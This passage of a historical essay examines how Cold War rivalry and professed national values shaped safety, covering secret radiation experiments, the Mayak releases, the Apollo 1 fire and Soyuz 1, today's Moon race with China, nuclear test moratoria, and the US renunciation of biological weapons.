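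Claims must arrive by 31 December 2027. Stone (2025) criticises the deadline because it again leaves families unsure whether Congress will renew the programme. A House bill introduced in August 2026 would cover more communities and extend the programme by 15 years, according to Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026).

### Experiments on people, and a secret rule about consent

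The 1995 committee also examined experiments on human subjects. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out how much a worker could safely absorb. The patients bore the risk for the workers' protection, and almost none had agreed to it. In 1947 a Commission official ordered that documents on human experiments be kept secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), a report by congressional staff, later described 31 radiation experiments on about 695 people. The 1995 committee recommended apologies and compensation where the government had hidden the facts to avoid embarrassment or legal liability.

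Meanwhile, on 26 February 1953, the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, had made the Nuremberg Code binding on military research into defences against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. American judges trying Nazi doctors had set out the code in 1947. It has ten principles for experiments on people, the first of which requires voluntary consent. Wilson also required that consent be given in writing before a witness. Stephen Jackson, a Pentagon lawyer, had insisted on adopting the principles whole. He argued that they already had international legal standing, and that critics would otherwise say the Americans used only the parts that suited them.

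Jackson used America's claim to better values to defend a safeguard. A country that had condemned Nazi doctors under these principles could hardly exempt its own doctors. But the Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953) also opened the way to experiments. It begins by calling human subjects "the only feasible means" of realistically testing some defences.

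Wilson's office stamped the memorandum Top Secret, and it stayed classified until 1975, according to markings reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Wilson Memorandum*. In 1953 the Army's chief of staff issued instructions for carrying it out, so some officers knew the rule. But many researchers never saw it, and soldiers who had never heard of it could not invoke it. In 1958 the Army secretly gave LSD to James Stanley, a sergeant who had volunteered to test protective clothing.

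### Mayak and the question of openness

The Soviet Union made its plutonium at Mayak, in the southern Urals. From 1949 to 1956 the plant released about 2.75 million curies of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. The managers were under great pressure to supply Stalin's first bombs, and the plant was producing more waste than it could safely store. About 28,000 people lived along the river. In long-term studies of these residents, leukaemia and other cancers were more common among those who had received higher radiation doses.

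A waste tank at Mayak exploded on 29 September 1957 after its cooling failed. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town on the map. About 2 million curies of radioactivity drifted over a region where some 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved more than 10,000 of them, some within days and others after more than a year, without telling them why.

The Soviet government claimed to protect working people and to lead the world's "camp of peace", yet it exposed people living along the Techa River to far more danger than the Green Run posed. It admitted the 1957 explosion only in 1989, although Zhores Medvedev, an exiled biologist, had described it in a British magazine in 1976. The CIA had received reports of the explosion years before Medvedev's article and had also kept them secret.

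Comparisons within each country help separate the effect of openness from that of the values its government professed. Soviet leaders still professed socialism when the admission came in 1989, but censorship had weakened. Russia passed a compensation law for Mayak's victims in 1993. In the United States, the same Commission ran both Hanford and Nevada in the name of the free world. The Nevada flashes were visible hundreds of miles away, so ranchers, newspapers and a senator could all complain, and the Commission had tightened its rules by 1955. Outsiders could not complain about the Green Run at Hanford until 1986. Much of what the public now knows about it came from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, a law with no Soviet equivalent.

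Openness does not explain everything, though. Hanford cut its iodine emissions a thousandfold while the public knew nothing about them, because its staff and the Commission thought wartime risks were no longer acceptable. Mayak secretly diverted most of its waste away from the Techa in 1951, after surveying the river. Publicity gave the people of St. George only limited protection, because officials took the measurements and decided what to say about them.

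Professed values probably did more good where outsiders had legal ways to hold the government to them, and those legal ways were partly a product of the values. Comparing the two countries can't show how much each contributed, because the countries differed in other ways. The Soviet Union was poorer, had lost about 27 million people in the war, and was behind in the race. The Techa is also a far smaller river than the Columbia, which diluted much of Hanford's waste.

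## The space race: proving a system's worth by a deadline

The United States wanted the whole world to watch its astronauts, whereas Hanford's managers could hide their risks from the neighbours. American leaders treated the race to the Moon as a way to show that a free society could outdo a communist one, and only landing first would show it. This made safety work harder to justify, because every test or redesign used up time before a deadline the president had publicly announced.

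### Kennedy's case for the Moon

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Six weeks later, in *Urgent National Needs*, Kennedy (1961) told Congress that the country's strength and convictions had made it the leader "in freedom's cause". In the passage on space, reprinted in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, he described a worldwide battle "between freedom and tyranny" and said Soviet feats in space were influencing people everywhere as they decided which road to take. He asked for a commitment to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the end of the decade.

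Kennedy's goal included returning the astronaut safely, so the mission would count as a failure if he died, even if he reached the moon first. Kennedy acknowledged that the United States took an extra risk by acting "in full view of the world", but he thought this would raise its standing when it succeeded.

Kennedy was blunter in private. On 21 November 1962 he met NASA's leaders to discuss whether to spend about $440 million more to bring the first landing forward from October 1967 to May 1967. Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* prints part of the secret recording. Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, that the Soviet Union had made the Moon "a test of the system", and that he himself was "not that interested in space". He said it would be very serious if the United States came second by six months because NASA had given the landing too little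 priority.

Webb preferred the broader aim of leading in space. He didn't want to declare the landing NASA's top priority, partly because nobody yet knew whether people could live in weightlessness for long enough. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, warned that they knew nothing about the Moon's surface and could have "a terrible disaster" landing on it. Kennedy accepted that the research needed for the landing had to be done, but said other research could wait.

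In the fuller *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Robert Seamans, who ran NASA's operations, said a crash programme that got into trouble could take longer than a better-paced one. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, recalled that the Mercury programme had taken 39 months instead of the planned 18 to 24. He opposed a public promise to land in 1967, though he also said NASA scheduled as tightly as it could "for purposes of keeping the pressure on". Kennedy did not decide on the funding that morning, and never ordered the crash programme.

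According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, there was no solid evidence in late 1962 of a Soviet lunar programme, and Soviet leaders had not yet committed to a Moon landing or taken Apollo seriously. They committed to one in 1964.

The deadline weakened one safeguard. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of crewed spaceflight, calculated that the first landing might slip to 1971. He therefore cut the planned uncrewed test flights of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, from six to three, and NASA flew only two. The second, in April 1968, shook badly and lost two engines. Engineers traced the faults, and the next Saturn V carried three men around the Moon that December. No crew ever died on a Saturn V, but NASA took the added risk to meet the deadline.

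### The Apollo 1 fire

Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were due to make the first crewed Apollo flight in February 1967. On 27 January they climbed into their spacecraft, on top of an unfuelled rocket on the launch pad in Florida, for a rehearsal in which the spacecraft would run on its own power.

Technicians sealed the hatches and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, about two pounds above normal air pressure. In orbit the pressure would be only 5 pounds. Materials burn much more fiercely in oxygen at the higher pressure, but NASA had tested some of the cabin's materials only at the lower pressure, according to Time's *Locking the Fire Doors*. The cabin contained nylon, foam and other flammable materials, some of which were there only for the ground test.

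The inner hatch opened inwards, and the crew needed at least 90 seconds to get out. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but feared that it might open by accident in space, so haste does not explain the design. Grissom had lost his Mercury capsule in 1961 after its explosive hatch blew too early.

At 6:31 p.m. the crew reported a fire. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* gives an electrical arc near the floor as the most probable cause, though investigators never proved it. The fire raised the cabin pressure, which held the hatch shut until the cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first call. The men soon lost consciousness and died from breathing toxic gases. Workers on the pad, whose emergency equipment was not designed for the smoke, took about five minutes to open the hatches.

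Specialists had warned of this danger. In 1964 Frank Hendel, a scientist at the spacecraft's builder, North American Aviation, wrote that pure oxygen was a fire hazard "especially great on the launching pad". American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* also lists several oxygen fires at test facilities between 1964 and 1966. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned the manager of the Apollo spacecraft about fires on the ground, according to American Spacecraft's *Tragedy and Recovery*.

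NASA's rules did not reflect these warnings. The agency classed a test as hazardous if it involved a danger such as a fuelled rocket, live explosives or an altitude chamber. The rehearsal involved none of those, so no fire, rescue or medical teams stood by.

People often cite another document, the Phillips review of December 1965, as an ignored warning. Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, reviewed North American's work to find out why the company kept missing its deadlines. In the *Phillips Report* (1965), he told the company that its work was late, over budget and below NASA's quality standards. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says the review had little direct bearing on the fire, and NASA officials testified that it had none. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure, pointing out that the spacecraft had been on the production line during the review and that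 nobody knew exactly what had started the fire.

### Complacency or the calendar

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blames complacency. NASA had used pure oxygen safely throughout its two earlier crewed programmes, Mercury and Gemini, and the committee could not otherwise explain why hundreds of trained people, including the astronauts, failed to see the danger. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said he would have been willing to enter the spacecraft on the day of the accident.

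The work was also rushed. North American delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and 623 more followed. Test teams worked around the clock from August, taking off only Christmas and New Year's Day. The evening before the rehearsal, they received 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure. The board found that the late revisions had not contributed to the fire, but all this work left people less time to ask whether the test was dangerous.

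The strongest evidence that the schedule held back safety improvements is Webb's testimony of November 1967, which appears in a footnote to the Senate committee's report. He said the redesign drew partly on knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of flammable material as an example of an improvement, but did not make clear whether NASA had known how to do it before the fire or had learned afterwards.

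Rivalry with the Soviet Union had produced the deadline in 1961, but by 1967 the deadline also governed contracts, budgets and work shifts. The Senate committee defended it as essential to efficient management, arguing that without a target the programme would need ever more time and money. The committee also mentioned national prestige, but it made the efficiency argument without mentioning the Soviet Union. An engineer could therefore cut corners to meet the date even if opposing tyranny was not a motive.

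The committee also wanted safety to come first "even at the expense of target dates". Brooke and Percy went further, writing that delaying the landing into the 1970s for safety would not be a political or technical disaster. They wanted NASA to treat the goal as "more incentive than directive".

After the fire, NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards in five seconds. It replaced nylon with materials such as a fire-resistant glass fibre and used a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen on the launch pad. NASA classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and set up a flight safety office independent of the managers running the flights. Congress created an outside Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel.

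The next Apollo crew flew in October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. The delay raised the programme's estimated cost by $472 million, or about 2%. It may have postponed the Moon landing only slightly, because a lunar module capable of landing was not ready until the summer of 1969, and Apollo 11 landed that July. Before the fire, fixing the spacecraft had seemed too slow, but NASA fixed it and still met Kennedy's deadline.

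### Soyuz 1 and the Nedelin disaster

On 23 April 1967 the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov alone in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft. Three more cosmonauts were to follow the next day in a second Soyuz and dock with him. But one of Komarov's solar panels failed to open and he had trouble controlling the craft, so officials cancelled the second launch and ordered him to return. His main parachute failed to come out properly, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

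Soviet officials knew that the Soyuz was unreliable. Of the three uncrewed craft they had tried to fly, one went out of control in orbit, one was lost in an explosion at the launch pad, and the third came down with a hole burned in its heat shield. Historians do not dispute those failures, but the space historian Asif Siddiqi and others doubt the claim that Gagarin, Komarov's backup, helped to compile a list of 203 defects that the security service suppressed. That claim rests on the recollections of one former KGB officer, published in the popular biography *Starman*. The story that Komarov died cursing the people who had sent him is also doubtful.

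The influence of political dates is harder to judge. May Day was a week away, and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, so Soviet leaders had good reason to want a success. But no document shows that they forced engineers to launch a craft the engineers had refused to approve. General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he felt less confident than before earlier flights, but he saw no strong enough reason to object.

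The Nedelin disaster of 24 October 1960 was worse, though it involved a missile rather than a spacecraft. Engineers in Kazakhstan had fuelled the first R-16, a new intercontinental missile, when they found leaks and electrical faults. They repaired it with the fuel still aboard because draining it would have delayed the launch by weeks. A faulty command lit the second-stage engine, which burned through the tanks below. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, had been sitting near the missile to hurry the work, and he died with many of the people working on it. Counts of the dead range from 74 to more than 120.

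Military need is enough to explain the rush to launch the R-16, which was supposed to give Khrushchev the large missile force he had already boasted of having. Popular accounts often say that Nedelin wanted a launch in time for the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November, and that may also be true.

### Did openness make spaceflight safer?

Americans liked to contrast their televised launches with Soviet secrecy, and the handling of the Apollo 1 fire partly supports that contrast. The review board issued a report of almost 3,000 pages within ten weeks, and senators published the transcript of a closed hearing. Outsiders could read how NASA had failed and check whether it had done what it promised.

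NASA did not volunteer everything, so openness depended on a leak and on a legislature that could demand answers. Most members of the review board worked for NASA, and the agency "clamped a tight lid" on speculation about the cause, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. Staff at the launch centre could discuss technical aspects of the accident only with the board, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the Phillips review in February 1967, officials said they knew of no such report. Congress first got it from an unofficial source. Mondale accused NASA of deliberately misleading the committee and warned that the resulting loss of confidence would seriously hurt both the agency and the country.

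The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and acknowledged the disaster only in 1989. It also hid the death of Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut who died in March 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. It acknowledged Komarov's death, which would have been difficult to hide once it had announced his flight, and gave him a state funeral. But it told the public nothing about the earlier Soyuz failures.

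Soviet engineers corrected their mistakes despite the secrecy of their programme. They reworked the parachute system, made more uncrewed flights and launched the next crewed Soyuz on 26 October 1968, 15 days after the first crewed Apollo. Crewed flights had stopped for about 18 months in the Soviet programme and 20 months in the American one. Openness therefore cannot be the only reason that NASA paused and made repairs, since both countries needed spacecraft that worked.

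Secrecy stopped each side from learning from the other. After Komarov died, Webb asked whether the lives already lost might have been saved "if we had known each other's hopes, aspirations and plans". Had NASA known of Bondarenko's death in an oxygen fire, it might have taken it more seriously than a journal article. But NASA had already heard of several oxygen fires in the United States and had not changed its rules.

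Publicity can also work against safety. Webb worried in 1962 that if the Moon was publicly NASA's first priority, failing to reach it would be a political liability. Kennedy's deadline was public, so missing it would have embarrassed the country even if nobody had been hurt. The Soviet cases suggest that this kind of pressure does not require publicity, since Nedelin was rushing a project that almost nobody knew about. It does not require a foreign rival either. The race to the Moon had been over for 17 years when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven people. A presidential commission found that NASA's effort to keep up an ambitious flight schedule had contributed to the accident.

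A public deadline and a public inquiry create opposite pressures on safety, and a government can have one without the other. Brooke and Percy's advice would have kept the inquiries and loosened the deadline.

### An offer to go together

Kennedy himself was looking for a way out of the race. In Vienna in June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal, he suggested a joint Moon mission to Khrushchev, who was not interested. In a September 1963 recording released by the JFK Library (2011), Kennedy asked Webb why they should spend so much to put a man on the Moon, and worried that without a military use it would "look like a stunt".

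In September 1963, Kennedy proposed a joint expedition in a speech to the United Nations, asking why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition". His view of Soviet communism had not changed, so believing his own system was better did not commit him to racing. A joint mission would have removed the penalty for coming second, and with it much of the reason to hurry.

Khrushchev again showed little enthusiasm. His son Sergei later said that Khrushchev had been coming round to the idea, but this is one relative's memory, and Khrushchev never announced such a decision. Congress soon barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent. Kennedy died two months after the speech, and discussion of the offer faded early in Lyndon Johnson's presidency.

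### The race with China

China aims to land people on the Moon by 2030, and American politicians now cite that target as a reason to move faster. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Jim Bridenstine, a former head of NASA, said that the United States was highly unlikely to land before China unless something changed. Mike Gold, an executive at the space company Redwire, argued that the first countries to arrive would write the rules there, a modest version of the claim that being first brings lasting power.

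According to press accounts of a NASA staff meeting that month, Sean Duffy, then the agency's acting head, promised to beat China. He said NASA should care about safety, but that safety could sometimes become the enemy of progress. In October he reopened the competition to build the lander, complaining that SpaceX was behind schedule. He cited the race with China and the wish to land during President Trump's term. The second reason would apply even if China had no space programme. In December Trump ordered a return to the Moon by 2028.

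Artemis III, the third flight of NASA's current Moon programme, was to make the programme's first landing. In February 2026, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, concluded that NASA could not carry out the mission as planned with appropriate margins of safety, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The mission would have combined a new lander, new spacesuits, complicated dockings and a landing near the Moon's south pole. The panel also thought that SpaceX would probably not have the lander ready in the next few years.

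NASA then added a test flight before the first landing. Artemis III will no longer land, and the first landing has moved to Artemis IV, with 2028 as the target, according to *NASA's own safety watchdog says moon landing plan is too risky* (2026). This is the opposite of Mueller's decision to remove several test flights. Safety may not have been the only reason for the change, since the lander was also running late. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, welcomed the panel's report in a statement, saying that independent assessments would make NASA better and that the agency was "wholly committed to transparency".

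Competition with China can also be an argument for this kind of caution. If both countries meet their targets, the United States will land on the Moon about two years before China. After Apollo 1, NASA took more than 20 months to fly another crew, so one fatal accident could use up nearly all of that lead.

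## Restraint as proof of better values: test bans and biological weapons

A government can advertise its values through restraint as well as through spectacular achievements like Kennedy's Moon programme. It can stop testing a weapon or destroy its stockpile, and say that a decent country doesn't need such things. If this impresses other countries, the government gains standing, and its rival has to match the step or explain why it won't.

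Restraint is weak evidence of good values if a government gives up little by it. A government that stops testing just after finishing a series of tests may only be pausing. A larger sacrifice is better evidence, because a government that cared only about winning wouldn't make it, but it leaves the country weaker if the rival carries on. As a way around this problem, the psychologist Charles Osgood suggested in 1962 that one side announce a series of small concessions, none big enough to endanger it, and make larger ones as the other side responds. The rival also has to be able to verify the concessions, which was often the main obstacle during the Cold War.

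### The testing pause of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little by making the offer and embarrassed Washington. The Americans and British tested anyway, and Khrushchev decided to resume.

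Sakharov, who was still designing Soviet bombs, objected. His public writing against tests had started as propaganda. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, Igor Kurchatov, asked him in 1957 for an article denouncing the "clean bomb", an American design meant to leave less fallout. Sakharov calculated that even a clean one-megaton explosion (equal to a million tons of TNT) would make enough radioactive carbon to kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years. The estimate applied equally to Soviet bombs. He assumed that even tiny doses of radiation do proportionate harm, which scientists still dispute.

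In 1958 Sakharov proposed waiting at least a year after Khrushchev's announcement before testing again. In a memoir passage reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he listed ways to limit the effect of the delay on weapons development. Designers could rework the devices due for testing so that the military could adopt them untested, rely more on computers, and find experiments that did not require a full explosion. Kurchatov took the idea to Khrushchev, who turned it down.

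All three powers stopped testing that autumn anyway. Eisenhower had offered in August to suspend tests for a year while they negotiated a treaty. They had signed nothing, but from early November 1958 none of them tested a weapon for almost three years. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which instruments could not reliably distinguish from small earthquakes. The US government wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies.

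In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists at a Kremlin meeting that nuclear tests would resume. Sakharov alone objected openly, arguing that new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev answered over dinner that scientists should leave politics to politicians, that the Soviet Union had to act from strength because its enemies understood nothing else, and that he would be a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov went back to work, and on 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons that had been developed under his leadership. It is still the most powerful bomb ever tested.

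Moscow still claimed to have better values when it resumed nuclear testing. In an official statement quoted by Time magazine at the time, it said that NATO had left it no choice and that it was resuming "with a heavy heart". It also blamed France, a NATO member that had begun testing in the Sahara in 1960. Khrushchev told the philosopher Bertrand Russell that the Soviet Union was improving its weapons so that mankind might never experience nuclear war, according to BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's letters.

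India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, warned Khrushchev about world opinion, as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961) shows. Khrushchev replied, according to another record of their talks in the same archive, that a test ban would not stop anyone from producing bombs, and that newcomers could object that the existing nuclear powers only wanted to protect their monopoly. Khrushchev lost little standing over the Soviet tests. Leaders of the non-aligned countries, meeting in Belgrade that week, criticised them only mildly.

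During the pause, the United States had no way to check whether the Soviet Union was preparing to test. American instruments picked up the first Soviet explosion at once, but American officials had not known that Soviet scientists had been preparing for it since at least July. The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

Sakharov had a worse experience that year. Two Soviet laboratories had built nearly identical bombs, and he begged officials to test only one. Competition between the laboratories led officials to test both, and the second explosion spread deadly fallout while teaching them little. Sakharov later wrote that he put his head on the table and wept.

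### Kennedy's speech and the treaty of 1963

By June 1963 both countries had finished their new test series, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Kennedy (1963), in *JFK Commencement Address at American University*, rejected the view that talk of peace was useless until Soviet leaders became more enlightened. He hoped they would, but he asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude too. He described a Soviet military text that accused American imperialists of planning a preventive war. He called its claims baseless and warned Americans against forming an equally "distorted and desperate view of the other side".

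Kennedy called communism "profoundly repugnant" and blamed most of the world's tension on the communist drive to impose it on others. But his case for a treaty did not depend on the Soviets being good. He said that even the most hostile nations would keep the treaty obligations that were in their own interest, and only those. He acknowledged that no treaty could rule out cheating, but argued that an effective one would be much less risky than an uncontrolled arms race. Someone who shared all of Strauss's opinions about the Kremlin's morals could still have accepted this argument.

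To show American good faith, Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The United States gave up little by this, since it had completed its atmospheric tests the previous November and could go on testing underground. Kennedy also said that the quality of American society had to justify the country's efforts abroad, and that in too many American cities freedom was incomplete.

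Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev praised it. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text in ten days. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground.

The speech deserves less credit than the speed of the agreement suggests. Khrushchev had already agreed to the talks that Kennedy announced in it. Since 1959, the United States had also been offering a ban that left out underground tests, and Moscow had kept refusing it. By 1963, however, both countries had been through the scare over Cuba and finished their test series, and Khrushchev's growing quarrel with China had made better relations with Washington more useful to him.

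The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with convincing the Soviet leadership, and he later wrote that he was proud of his contribution to the treaty. In *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, his colleague Viktor Adamskii describes how physicists at their laboratory, worried about the medical effects of fallout, urged Moscow to accept a ban on all but underground tests. Their moral concern probably mattered because it came with a workable proposal that had already been made.

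The treaty needed no inspectors because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory. Fermi and Rabi had counted on the same ability in 1949. The treaty also required little military sacrifice. Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs partly by promising a vigorous underground testing programme, and both countries tested more bombs after the treaty than before it. The treaty therefore did much more for public health than for disarmament. Sakharov believed that it had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions, though the estimate depends on his assumption about the harm from small doses of radiation. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

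### Gorbachev stops alone

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, halted all Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Unlike Kennedy's pledge, the halt included underground tests, so the Soviets gave up more. The Reagan administration dismissed it as a propaganda ploy. In December Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome in the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the offer was deliberately vague, but that the administration then began to listen because the Soviets had refused such visits for 25 years.

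The United States still did not join. It wanted to develop new warheads and to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. When Gorbachev extended the halt for the last time in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. Analysts at FBIS (1986), the US government's foreign media monitoring service, thought the extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. Gorbachev had already responded in April to the charge that his disarmament proposals were propaganda. If they were, he asked visiting members of Congress, "why not test his intentions by accepting our proposal?" The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published the remark.

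The Soviet Union went without testing for almost 19 months, while the United States exploded more than 20 devices. The Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, three weeks after the first American test of the year.

The appeal to world opinion did not persuade the US government, which thought it needed the tests. But the halt in testing did produce evidence that the Soviets would accept some inspection. In July 1986 they let scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismometers near their main test site in Kazakhstan. American officials had long argued that a closed society would never allow this.

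Unilateral restraint worked much faster in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush telephoned Gorbachev to say he was about to announce large withdrawals of nuclear weapons. On 5 October Gorbachev told him of matching Soviet cuts, as History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* recounts. Neither step relied on a treaty or inspectors. But both governments already wanted to make these cuts. The Soviet Union was falling apart, both feared losing track of its smaller nuclear weapons, and neither had much use for its own smaller weapons any longer.

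### Nixon gives up germ weapons

The United States had been making biological weapons since the Second World War. By 1969 protests against the Vietnam War had drawn attention to them, and in April the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected more criticism. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, adds that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave studies of the weapons to Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who was now Nixon's national security adviser. The studies argued that the weapons were very risky and of limited use.

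In the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), officials raise the moral question but quickly move on to military usefulness. On 30 October Kissinger asked whether moral grounds would stop the United States from using germs first even if it could hide having done so. Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine using them first, but thought the country would also be using nuclear weapons by then. Kissinger asked why it would need germs if it was already using nuclear weapons. Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, said it would depend on how much destruction they wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger wondered whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe.

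Everyone at the meeting also agreed that a country could acquire germ weapons before it could acquire nuclear ones. This gave the United States a selfish reason to want all germ weapons banned, since it already had nuclear weapons and poorer countries might find germs a cheap substitute.

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the meeting with Nixon on 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, began by defending the weapons. He said that agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, that the production plant would take two to three years to reopen if it were closed, and that the American programme was "the only free-world program". Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pointed out that the diseases might take two weeks to appear and that retaliation might take another two. Wheeler then conceded that the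 chiefs felt less strongly about germ weapons than about chemical ones. Laird, who spoke later, thought germ weapons deterred nobody. Nixon wanted a public statement that would show "the right leadership" while taking national security into account.

One week later, in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) renounced biological weapons and limited future work to defence. He warned that the weapons could cause global epidemics and harm future generations, and hoped that "the examples that we set today" would contribute to peace.

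Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons helps to separate his moral reasons from his military ones. He called their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", which is stronger moral language than anything he said about biological weapons. But he gave up biological weapons, which his advisers considered useless, and promised only not to use chemical weapons first. He kept a chemical stock for retaliation because his advisers thought it deterred a Soviet chemical attack.

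Moral pressure still contributed to the decision. The programme was small, at $7 million a year, and could have continued for decades without anyone asking what it was for, but public disgust made Laird ask. The wish for credit also explains why Nixon announced the decision so publicly. According to Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff the next day that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved such things.

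At first, the United States gave up less than it seemed to. Kissinger's briefing notes, the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, said that the country could quickly make germ weapons again if it kept its factory ready. But the government destroyed its stocks, extended the ban to toxins (poisons made by living things) in 1970, and turned the factory in Arkansas into a civilian research centre, after which reversing the decision would have been slow.

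### A treaty without inspectors

At the October meeting Vannoy had said that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" to find out whether another country could produce germ weapons. The CIA's representative agreed, and admitted that the agency had no information on Soviet plans. Being unable to detect violations would normally have ended any talk of a treaty, but Richard Pedersen of the State Department pointed out that if the United States was going to give up the weapons anyway, it could support a treaty for whatever benefits it brought. Even if another country cheated, the United States would not have given up anything it still meant to keep.

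The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work for peaceful and protective purposes. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories whose official purpose was to make vaccines and other civilian products. Together with the military's own institutes, Biopreparat became the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. They worked on plague, smallpox and antibiotic-resistant anthrax.

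On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died, most of whom had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the plant. Soviet authorities blamed infected meat. Meselson, who had argued for the American renunciation of biological weapons, found this explanation plausible through the 1980s. He was able to investigate in the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and his team traced the outbreak to the plant by mapping where the victims had been that day. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had already acknowledged that the military was responsible.

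Nixon's example failed to influence Moscow. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's announcement was a trick. American statements over the next 22 years did not persuade him otherwise, and he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no weapons programme. Sakharov thought Stalin would also have suspected a trick if Truman had held back from developing the hydrogen bomb.

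American secrecy made the example less convincing. Wampler notes that the CIA defied Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, but this became public only in 1975, when Biopreparat already existed. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American double agents did more harm by feeding Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. If he is right, one part of the American government was undermining another part's attempt to prove its good intentions.

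The renunciation still looks like a sound decision for American security. The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale for almost two decades, but the only people its programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens, and no one has identified a crisis in which the United States was worse off for lacking germ weapons. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Nixon's advisers had seen that germs were slow and hard to control, and Soviet cheating did not make them more useful to the United States.

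But the decision depended on having a substitute. Vannoy warned in 1969 that a strict nuclear agreement might leave the United States facing strong Soviet germ weapons with nothing to match them. A country cannot assume it would be as safe giving up a capability that nothing else could replace.

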